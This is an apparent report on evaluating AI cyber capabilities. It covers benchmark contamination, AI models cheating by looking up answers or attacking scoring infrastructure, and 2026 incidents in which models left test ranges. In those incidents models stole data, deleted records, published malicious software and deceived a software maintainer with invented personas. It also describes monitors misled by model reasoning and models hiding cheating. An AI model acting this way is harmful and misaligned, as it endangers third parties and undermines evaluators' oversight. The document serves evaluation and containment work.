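A reviewer with access to the tasks and transcripts should check how the model got its answers. A model can produce a correct flag without the skill the task is meant to measure, in three main ways. Its training data may have included the solution. It may have found the answer during the test, online or in a file that someone left on a machine. Or it may have taken a shortcut, for example by attacking the software that runs the test instead of the target.

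The first two are forms of contamination. Automatic marking counts all three as successes. Lookups and shortcuts usually leave traces in the log of a run, but a remembered solution can look just like skill.

### Solutions in the training data

IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes a long-standing culture among hackers of sharing what they learn in talks, blog posts and free tools. Its author, Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM, points out that all of this can now become training data.

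Training platforms add many public solutions, because learners publish write-ups of retired exercises and the platforms release official solutions. Evaluators value retired exercises for their human baselines, but these are also the exercises whose solutions are most likely to be in a model's training data.

Fussell expects experts to start keeping their most advanced work within private groups. But he thinks the basic material that beginners learn from, which is most of what training platforms teach, will stay public.

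*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) discusses PentestGPT, a tool that uses language models to test networks. Its developers acknowledged early that the models might have read walkthroughs of the practice machines. They asked the models whether they knew the machines, and they included some released after 2021, the cutoff for OpenAI's training data at the time. Using newer machines was a better check than asking, which is weak because a model may have learned a solution without connecting it to the machine's name.

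That method is harder to use now. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that the training data of Anthropic's current models runs to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of tasks that are certainly new. Some developers give more than one cutoff date. The main training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra ended in September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026, so an evaluator who relied on the first date would treat eight months of tasks the model may have seen as new. The review found no stated cutoff date for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

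Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on older and newer tasks within one benchmark. *PentestEval* (2025) separates vulnerabilities that became public before a model's training data ended from those that became public later or remain undisclosed. If a model does much better on the first group, its training data may have included the answers, but those tasks may also just be easier.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, had the same problem with a larger comparison. They tested three models, each with two harnesses, on 180 CTF tasks from 2017 to 2023 and on five live competitions in 2025. With up to three attempts per task, the average success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the new ones. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, rates the two sets as broadly similar in difficulty. But its ratings apply to whole competitions, and Lee and colleagues say they can't separate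 the effects of contamination and difficulty.

They also repeated the old tasks with an instruction not to use any prior knowledge of them. The average for two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop suggests that prior knowledge of the tasks helped, but a model can't forget something on request, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge, which was allowed.

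The three models ranked in the same order on the old and new tasks, even though their scores were more than twice as high on the old ones. If that holds for other models, old tasks may be good enough for ranking them. Old tasks are much less suitable for deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

Models seem to rarely remember the flags themselves. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 tasks from four public benchmarks, including a set from Hack The Box. The models recovered 1,056 flags, and human reviewers attributed only nine to memory. But a model that remembers the method instead of the flag will carry out the attack correctly, and this analysis would count that as a genuine solution. Nobody has a good way to measure this kind of memory in a model whose training data is secret.

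A low score on public exercises is easier to interpret than a high one. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's coding model with three others on ten Hack The Box machines. The testers told the models what kinds of vulnerability to expect and which intermediate steps to complete. On average the models completed 41% to 54% of the steps, and none fully took over a machine. If the models had seen write-ups of these machines, that didn't help them enough to fully take one over.

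### Answers found during the test

In early August 2026, the American testing firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had read the answers to a cyber benchmark instead of solving the tasks. Kimi had copied the benchmark's public repository, which included the answers, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

*Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, a report in The Standard, described this as an escape. Frontier clarified on 8 August that Kimi did not have open access to the internet. According to ComplexDiscovery, the test environment blocked most of the web but allowed connections for maintaining software packages, so Kimi could still reach GitHub. Forkast reports that Kimi did not go on to attack any outside system.

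Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was responsible. Frontier, which had used AISI's Inspect software, said it had found a leak in the test environment. AISI replied that Inspect's users are responsible for its settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Either way, anyone who looked only at Kimi's score would have credited it with hacking skills it hadn't used.

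Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that Kimi's behaviour suggested it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. The incident is weak evidence for that, because leading American models have also looked up answers. In 2025 CAISI, as the American government's testing centre was then called, searched its old test records. It found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve Cybench tasks three times, and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. One of the flags GPT-5 found was in Hack The Box's format. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file, where models had found it without needing the internet.

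Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs succeeded by using answers found online. Looking up answers had a much larger effect in *CTFusion*. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one of their harnesses, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag and eight by using a write-up.

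The set-up explains part of the difference. The *CTFusion* harness began every task with a web search, whereas CAISI reviewed records of ordinary tests. Some of the improvement in *CTFusion* was legitimate, since human players look up techniques too. A buyer therefore can't assume a lookup rate measured with one harness will apply to another.

Using tasks newer than the training data doesn't stop a model from looking up a recently published solution. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) concludes that a benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that models won't look up the answers. The evaluator has to check each run for lookups.

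### Shortcuts past the skill being tested

In July 2026, AISI published the most detailed figures on prohibited behaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition includes looking up solutions and doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

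All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

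These are rates of attempts, most of which may not affect a score. They are also minimum figures, because AISI searched the logs with another AI model, which may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and it thinks the details of training matter more. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small and could be due to chance.

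AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating hasn't affected any of its published results, but that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even when evaluators catch all the cheating, checking takes time that they may not have before a release.

In one of AISI's tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI says the attempt could have worked if its systems had been less secure. Evaluators should confirm that every task has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task as intended has more opportunity to look for another way.

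CAISI found that in 4.8% of runs on its internal version of CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities, the model succeeded through a shortcut, causing the required effect without using the intended vulnerability. Several models found shortcuts in the same tasks, which suggests that flaws in the tasks were partly responsible. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that the benchmark's developers have since fixed some of these flaws and that success rates fell.

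Milner and colleagues applied a stricter test by checking whether the log showed the model carrying out an attack before it obtained the flag. This was true of 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The typical figure was 81% for the Hack The Box tasks and 62% for Cybench. When they counted only the flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. On the Hack The Box tasks, the new ranking of the six models was almost unrelated to the old one.

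Not all the other flags were the result of cheating. Some tasks are so simple that a model can read the flag without attacking anything, and in others it can calculate the answer without using any tools. The AI judges also had no official solutions to compare with the logs. When security researchers rechecked a sample, they agreed with 86.7% of the verdicts that a model had not demonstrated an attack, which is good agreement but leaves room for a fair number of mistakes. Milner and colleagues' result is better evidence that many public CTFs are poor tests of hacking than that the models are dishonest.

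An unintended route may be valid evidence of skill. A real intruder doesn't care which weakness the builder intended, and the Astra models' use of a misconfigured router in Zero Energy was still an attack on the simulated company. Breaking into the scoring software may take just as much skill, but it is weak evidence that the model could break into a company. The evaluator needs to decide which systems are within scope before the runs begin. Otherwise, it will be tempted to choose the scope that gives the score it prefers.

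### What the remedies can catch

No single remedy deals with all three problems.

| Remedy | Solution in the training data | Answer found during the test | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Helps, until they leak | Helps, unless the answers are within reach | No help |
| Altered copies | Helps against memorised text, less against memorised methods | Helps if the flag changes too | No help |
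| Live competitions | Helps against known answers, less against familiar patterns | Helps until someone publishes a solution | No help |
| Hidden marker strings | Can reveal some copying | No help | No help |
| Transcript review | Seldom helps | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on access | No help | Helps | Blocks some |

Altering a task can show whether a model depends on familiar wording. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 23 altered versions of each of 16 Python challenges, keeping the weakness and the method of attack the same. The researchers, who included staff from Imperial College London and AISI, then tested 13 model configurations on all the versions.

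Changing the names in the code made little difference. Adding one kind of useless code usually didn't matter much either, and average success stayed above 80% even when the researchers also changed the names. It fell to 64% when they added four kinds at once, and below 30% when they used software designed to make code hard to read.

The small effect of new names suggests that the models weren't just recognising the text of these challenges. The larger drops don't show that they were recognising it, because unreadable code is also harder for a model that has never seen the original. A model that had memorised the method could still have used it, since every version had the same solution. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, mostly easy ones, so the results may not apply to a whole network. Renaming the machines on a range is simple, but replacing the route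 to the goal takes almost as much work as building a new range.

Live competitions provide new tasks. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven competitions that the company entered in the first half of 2025, two of which were about defending networks. The company entered them partly because Claude couldn't have seen the answers in its training data.

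Claude's results varied widely between competitions, and together they showed the limits of its ability at the time much better than one contest could have. It solved 32 of 41 challenges in PicoCTF, which is for high school students, and finished in the top 3% of teams. In Hack The Box's AI vs Human contest, it solved 19 of 20. In a competition for technology companies organised by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 in the first hour but only two more over the next two days. It solved none in PlaidCTF or the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest competitions.

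A competition is a poor substitute for a controlled test, however. Final placings can depend on accidents. Claude started the Hack The Box contest 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. It came 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. Evaluators also can't repeat a live competition as often as they like, and Lee and colleagues couldn't run theirs enough times to calculate reliable margins of error.

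The human results are also becoming less useful. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that players now use AI widely. At Insomni'hack, a competition in the 2025–26 season, the top team used it to solve 27 of 30 challenges. A model that matches such a team has matched people who use AI, which is a different standard from the one Anthropic used in early 2025.

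New challenges can also be variations on old ones. Macaulay and colleagues say that easy and medium cryptography challenges mostly use well-known attacks, which models are good at recognising. They found that harder web challenges are difficult for AI partly because nobody has written about anything similar, and that they become easier once a write-up appears. A competition is therefore most useful while it is still running, and its tasks soon join the public collections that evaluators are trying to avoid.

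Evaluators can also hide a marker, a unique and meaningless string, in a task's files. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any file that contains it, and evaluators can check whether a model can reproduce it. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers cooperating and on people copying the files intact. Someone who writes a blog post about an exercise will normally leave the marker out, so a model may have read the solution even if it can't reproduce the marker.

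Reading the transcripts is the most useful check for lookups and shortcuts. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it built a system, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, in which several AI models review each transcript and people check what the models flag. The AI reviewers became more accurate when CAISI gave them the official solutions. But this requires sharing the solutions, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that benchmark developers might share them only on request.

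Simpler checks don't work well. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unsupported flags by searching for certain keywords in the command that produced them. The search picked out 28.2% of the properly supported solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless. Asking the model isn't reliable either. The models in AISI's analysis described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. For Opus 4.7, that reasoning was missing in 87% of cases.

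Thorough review is even harder in a commercial test. Irregular runs thousands of simulations in two or three days, which produces too many transcripts for anyone to read closely in that time. A customer should ask how many transcripts people have read and how the company chose them. At a minimum, someone should read the transcript of every run that would change the conclusion, such as the only success on a hard task.

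A complete review of the transcripts can show a model opening a write-up during a test, but not whether it read one during training. The models' transcripts had also been altered in the attack on Hugging Face, so Angulo and colleagues recommend separately monitoring the boundary around a test.

A model with internet access may look up answers, so an online test may overestimate its ability. Cutting off access prevents most lookups and also protects outsiders. But attackers have the internet, and models use it for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation, so an offline test may underestimate a model. AISI used to allow access as standard because it wanted to measure the most a model could do.

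As a compromise, CAISI let models in its cyber tests install software and visit a short list of approved sites. This is sensible, but the Kimi case shows how it can fail, since a site that is useful for installing software may also host the answers. Before testing a model, evaluators should try to reach the answers themselves from inside the test environment.

Clear instructions help too. CAISI realised that it hadn't told models not to search for Cybench solutions, so it was partly testing how they interpreted an unstated rule. It now states the rule and recommends that evaluators discard or fail runs that break it. Telling a model not to cheat is not enough, as AISI's figures show, but it makes rejecting a run much easier to defend.

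### How a private task leaks

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways a model can get information about a task's answer, and they argue that keeping the task private prevents only one of them, which is the task itself appearing in the training data. The other four are public material the task is based on, later events that reveal its answer, patterns it shares with other tasks, and lookups during the test.

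Public material is a particular problem in cybersecurity. If a vendor builds a secret task around a vulnerability that researchers have already described, the model may already know how to exploit it. Vendors also reuse designs that work, so a new network may have different machines and passwords but the same basic route to the goal as many published exercises.

A task can also become less private each time somebody uses it. When a vendor tests a model that runs on its developer's computers, the task's instructions and everything the model does pass through those computers. If the model succeeds, the developer may have a complete solution in its logs. The developer could then accidentally train a later model on that solution, unless it deletes the logs or keeps them out of its training data.

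Sharing one suite among several developers creates more of these opportunities. Irregular's better-known customers use its CTF suite, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also relies on it to assess a model's offensive ability. There is no public evidence that any developer has trained on Irregular's tasks, but outsiders can't check. A developer that gets its score back after every test can also gradually adjust its models and harnesses to the suite without training on any of the tasks.

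The risk is greater if the vendor also sells environments for training AI agents, as Hack The Box does. Milner and colleagues cite an example of such training, CTF-Dojo, which raised agents' scores by up to 11.6 percentage points using 486 successful CTF runs. They add that CTF-Dojo accepted any run that produced the right flag, without checking how, so the agents may have learned some shortcuts along with the skills.

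Practice isn't necessarily contamination, because a model that gets better at attacking networks through practice is more dangerous and should score higher. But a model may instead learn one vendor's habits, such as where its builders like to leave passwords. A simple check is to test the model on another builder's range too. If it does well only on ranges from the vendor that supplied its training, its score probably reflects familiarity with that vendor's habits.

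A vendor that sells both products can keep separate tasks and builders for each, and contracts can forbid developers to keep or train on test logs. The buyer should also ask how many developers have run each task and when the vendor last replaced it. Vendors won't always know whether a model has seen something similar. Angulo and colleagues have designed a short disclosure form for such cases, to be published with each score, that allows "unknown" as an answer.

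## Keeping the test cut off from real systems

An internet connection that lets a model look up answers also lets it attack people outside the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations while attempting exercises that Irregular had built. The exercises involved fictional companies, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI believed the network was closed. But it had a live internet connection, and one of the fictional companies shared its name with a real domain. Nothing stopped these models from going online, whereas in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident the models broke out of isolation.

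### What happened in Irregular's tests

Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Some models that had trouble reaching their intended target searched elsewhere and found real systems.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. In July it reported three incidents involving six runs. A fourth incident, disclosed in September, brought the total to seven runs. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each of these runs involved a single model working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

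| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried to abort the task first, but couldn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details and user data from one company and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | No, and it kept describing the internet as simulated |
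| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.7 incident happened because the simulated company had the same name as a real one. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company, but it missed this match because the real company's domain was obscure. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data. Irregular says that the instructions included the target's internal addresses and that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. In four runs, Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated company and attacked the real one. It assumed the real company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the company was reachable.

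An OpenAI model also attacked a real website that shared its fictional target's name, and then operated the site using login details it had found. OpenAI reported in August that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but Irregular had not yet finished its audit.

The victims were not a reliable source of warnings. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

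The models weren't reliable either. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident, making it clearer that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did it stop. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns. But Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

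Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30%. Ordinary exercises should lead to harmful actions much less often than one designed to provoke them. But a vendor runs thousands of simulations before a release, and a model that takes harmful actions in 30% of faulty exercises still needs a network that contains it.

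### Where Anthropic's and Irregular's accounts differ

Anthropic calls the open connection both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration". The first would mean that one company expected the connection to be open and the other expected it to be closed, while the second would mean that both wanted it closed and somebody got a setting wrong. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the connection, which suggests a wrong setting. Irregular says that internet access became available unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes essential to this type of test.

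It is unclear from the accounts whether it was a misunderstanding or a wrong setting. Irregular has promised clearer documentation, which would prevent a misunderstanding but not a wrong setting. Testing the connection from inside the range before the first run would reveal either problem.

The companies also disagree about whether one scenario was faulty or at least three. The shared name explains only one of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, so a better name would have protected only one company. Mythos 5 and the internal research model reached their victims by other routes. Closing the connection would have protected all the victims. Irregular now recommends checking names again before each run, since somebody may register a matching domain after the vendor has built the exercise. A vendor could also register the domain itself.

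Irregular doesn't think the incident reveals anything notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the real site lacked common protections and most leading models could have broken into it. This argument is persuasive about capabilities but less persuasive about behaviour, because in Anthropic's experiments different models responded quite differently to signs that they were attacking a real company.

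METR is better placed than either company to resolve these differences. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, which could be extended, and METR had not yet reported its findings when Anthropic announced it in September. Irregular had promised a white paper on internet access and good practice but gave no date. A buyer should look for both documents, but only METR's is likely to establish how many scenarios were faulty.

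### The range that AISI left online on purpose

In AISI's July 2026 incident, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, in which AISI was using seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

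Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs.

These rates don't show how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort by one agent.

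In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also messaged real people to try to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

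AISI gave the models more information about the scope than Anthropic did. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems that were off limits. But AISI didn't say what the models could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. Flaws in the prompt can't fully explain why models went out of bounds, because they also did so in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

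The connection was working as AISI intended, so checking it would not have prevented this incident. AISI misjudged the risk. It had considered open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

### How hard the runs were to find

AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer. The earliest was in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

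Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For most, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts automatically afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Suppose a reviewer picks *n* of the 141,006 transcripts at random and always recognises an attack on a real system. With six such runs in the collection, the chance of picking at least one is approximately

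1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)⁶.

Reading 1,000 transcripts gives about a 4% chance, and reading 10,000 gives about 36%. A 95% chance requires reading roughly 55,000, or 39% of the total. At ten minutes each, which is very little for a run that lasted ten hours or more, that would take one person four to five years of full-time work.

Even reviewing 55,000 transcripts would give only about a 13% chance of finding all three incidents. Four of the six runs belonged to the same incident, and the other two incidents each happened in a single run, so the reviewer could easily miss one of those two.

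In AISI's test, by contrast, a reviewer who read a random 30 of the 122 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad runs. Reading a sample is therefore useful for finding common misbehaviour, but it gives very little assurance about a test with thousands of runs and only a handful of attacks.

A short trial before the main test has the same weakness. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, a trial of 100 runs would have less than a 1% chance of producing one. Testers could have found the open connection in any affected run, so it makes more sense to check for one directly than to wait for a model to misuse it.

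Automated searches can cover every transcript, but they make mistakes. In Anthropic's first search, an AI agent missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the company found only while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

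False alarms are a particular problem in cyber tests. Irregular points out that the logs are full of attacks, because the models have been asked to attack, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms, compared with six real cases.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three July incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught these behaviours.

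Monitoring network traffic avoids much of this difficulty. A model in a closed range needs no outside connection except to the service that runs it, so any other connection should raise an alarm, however the model interprets its task. This rule doesn't work in a range with open internet access, where harmless downloads and attacks on third parties both produce outside traffic.

### What the new guidance asks for

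Three public bodies or groups of public bodies published relevant guidance in the autumn. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made to its tests with the NCSC's help. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around 1 October.

In the same month, three American agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), set out ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) in November, mainly for senior managers who have to authorise tests, including those with reduced safeguards.

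| | AISI | NIST, NSA and CISA | Australian Signals Directorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Design tests on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit | Give agents clear limits and rules of engagement | Consider how agents could misuse their tools, and don't rely on prompts alone |
| Network access | Tighter controls, with a reason for any internet access | Approved destinations only where possible, through a monitored gateway | Limited permissions and short-lived login details |
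| Monitoring | Watch tests as they run | Watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work | Plan for monitoring and human oversight |
| Shutdown | Be able to block actions as they happen | Build ways to stop agents quickly, and verify containment before restarting | Rehearse emergency shutdowns |
| Notification | Told GitHub and others affected by its own incident | Coordinate with affected parties, notify government and inform the public | Plan how to respond to incidents |

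The American guidance gives the broadest account of what to do after an incident. It also defines a "near-miss", an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. A range with an unintended internet connection would probably qualify even if no model used it. A buyer should ask the vendor to report near-misses, because Irregular's connection might have come to light earlier if someone had treated it as a serious fault in itself.

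Anthropic's rules, published in August, give more practical detail. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them. The evaluator must check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each exercise has a solution. It must also have the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, this happens inside a second isolated environment, in case the model gets out of the first.

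When setting a test's scope, Anthropic wants evaluators to tell a model what it must not do instead of describing what it cannot do. If the internet connection turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. This change is easy to make, and Opus 4.7's response to signs that the attack was unauthorised suggests that clear rules would have helped. But Mythos 5's behaviour supports the Australian warning against relying on such rules.

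The American advice to use fresh infrastructure for each run and restrict communication between agents would also have helped AISI, but only partly, because resetting the machines wouldn't have removed the messages and accounts its agents had left on GitHub. An evaluator that permits outside access also needs to remove what its agents leave on external systems.

Both AISI and Anthropic want monitoring that can intervene during a run. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of the first alert, which was quick for people investigating by hand. But a similar response might have come too late in Irregular's test, where the harmful software that Mythos 5 published was available for only about an hour and 15 systems installed it.

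The early version of Opus 4.6 had a different shutdown problem. It broke into real systems after failing to abort its task. A model should be able to end a run when it finds something wrong, and evaluators should test that option along with the emergency switch.

Evaluators can contain an incident quickly but still take days to notify others. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August that one of its models was involved. Some delay is understandable, because AISI had to work out what had happened in 122 long runs. But a developer might have the same model running in other tests, so it needs a preliminary warning before the investigation is complete. A contract should set a deadline for that warning and another for telling the organisations affected, whose login details may still be exposed.

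### Whether a realistic test needs the internet

Irregular makes the best public case for allowing internet access during tests. Attackers have it, so an isolated test may understate the danger. If the developer then releases the model with weak protections, any resulting harm falls on the public.

But access to real systems also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part in the test and may not find out about it. For example, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a maintainer who gained nothing from a more accurate score.

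Evaluators can also provide some of what an attacker would get from the internet. In July, AISI had allowed internet access mainly so that the models could download tools. In Zero Energy, it installed the tools in advance and kept the internet off, and the Astra models still succeeded. Success offline is strong evidence of ability, because more information is unlikely to have made the model less capable, but failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with the missing information.

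Internet access is easiest to justify when a model has failed offline and the release decision depends on whether it would succeed online. Few tests will meet both conditions. In those that do, the evaluator has a specific question to answer, which makes it easier to decide what access the model needs.

Limiting a model to approved sites reduces the risk less than it seems to. The worst incidents involved GitHub and PyPI, the main public library of Python software, which are among the first sites an evaluator would approve because they are so useful for getting tools. A model can do harm on a trusted site if it can open accounts, publish software or send messages there. The evaluator should let the model download but not upload, or give it a local copy of the software library and no internet connection.

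Anthropic now requires isolation by default. It will consider internet access for tests of unreleased models if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. AISI has also stopped allowing internet access by default. These policies seem right for current models, although they will make some tests less realistic. Isolation may not always be enough. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents of this kind, but warns that this may not remain true as models become stronger. The American guidance also tells organisations to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their defences.

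### Who is responsible for a shared set-up

In its tests with Anthropic, Irregular built the network and chose the company's name. Anthropic supplied a model without its usual cyber safeguards and told it there was no internet access. Either company could have discovered that this was false, but each apparently relied on the other.

Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good way to get things fixed, because the repairs don't have to wait for the companies to settle who was to blame. It doesn't mean Irregular was blameless. Anthropic's list of missed opportunities includes checks that both companies could have made, such as validating internet access and reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

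Official guidance has not yet divided these duties. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026; "SI" stands for "super intelligence"), a November bulletin about a May workshop, lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. A company that runs ranges for a developer doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups.

The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each side controls. A vendor should be responsible for whether the network matches the agreed description, and for the names, addresses and login details in its scenarios. It should also warn every customer about a fault in a shared exercise, since no single developer can see how far the fault extends.

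The developer should be accountable for running a model without safeguards on a vendor's range. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. Removing them made the vendor's network the main protection for outsiders, and Anthropic should have checked that protection itself. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can also cut it off when the vendor's controls fail.

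A government institute that builds its own range and switches off the filters has the duties that come with each. AISI accepted that its choices had contributed to the July incident, but developers still have an interest in how it tests their models. Even with an evaluator they trust, developers can refuse to remove safeguards until they have seen the network rules.

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI announced a review of how it works with outside testers. The review would cover how to identify risky tests, agree on their scope and assess requests for internet access or lower safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring, stopping a run and reporting incidents. That list would make a good outline for a contract, as long as the contract names someone to carry out each item. For isolation, it should name one person from each company, and neither should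 allow the first run until both have tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the range.

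## Scoring the runs and stating the uncertainty

After the last run, the evaluator must reduce hundreds of hours of logs to a few numbers. Every score leaves something out, and the same runs can look impressive under one score and disappointing under another.

| Score | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag found or not | Whether a run reached the end | How close a failed run came |
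| Steps completed | How far a run got | How hard each step was |
| Share of runs that finish | How reliably a model succeeds | Progress in the runs that failed |
| At least one success in several runs | Whether a model can do the task at all | How many attempts failed |
| Time horizon | How long a task, in human working time, a model can handle | Uncertainty about the human times |
| Cost per success | What an attacker might have to spend | How long a success takes |
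| SOLVE | How hard a task should be for a person | Whether models find it equally hard |

Counting steps gives credit for partial progress, but a model that gets stuck early never attempts the later steps. When the first version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

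Counting a task as solved after one success in several runs gives a much higher score than averaging the runs. A model with a 30% chance of success per run has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The higher score may be appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but on a defended network, failed attempts might trigger an alert.

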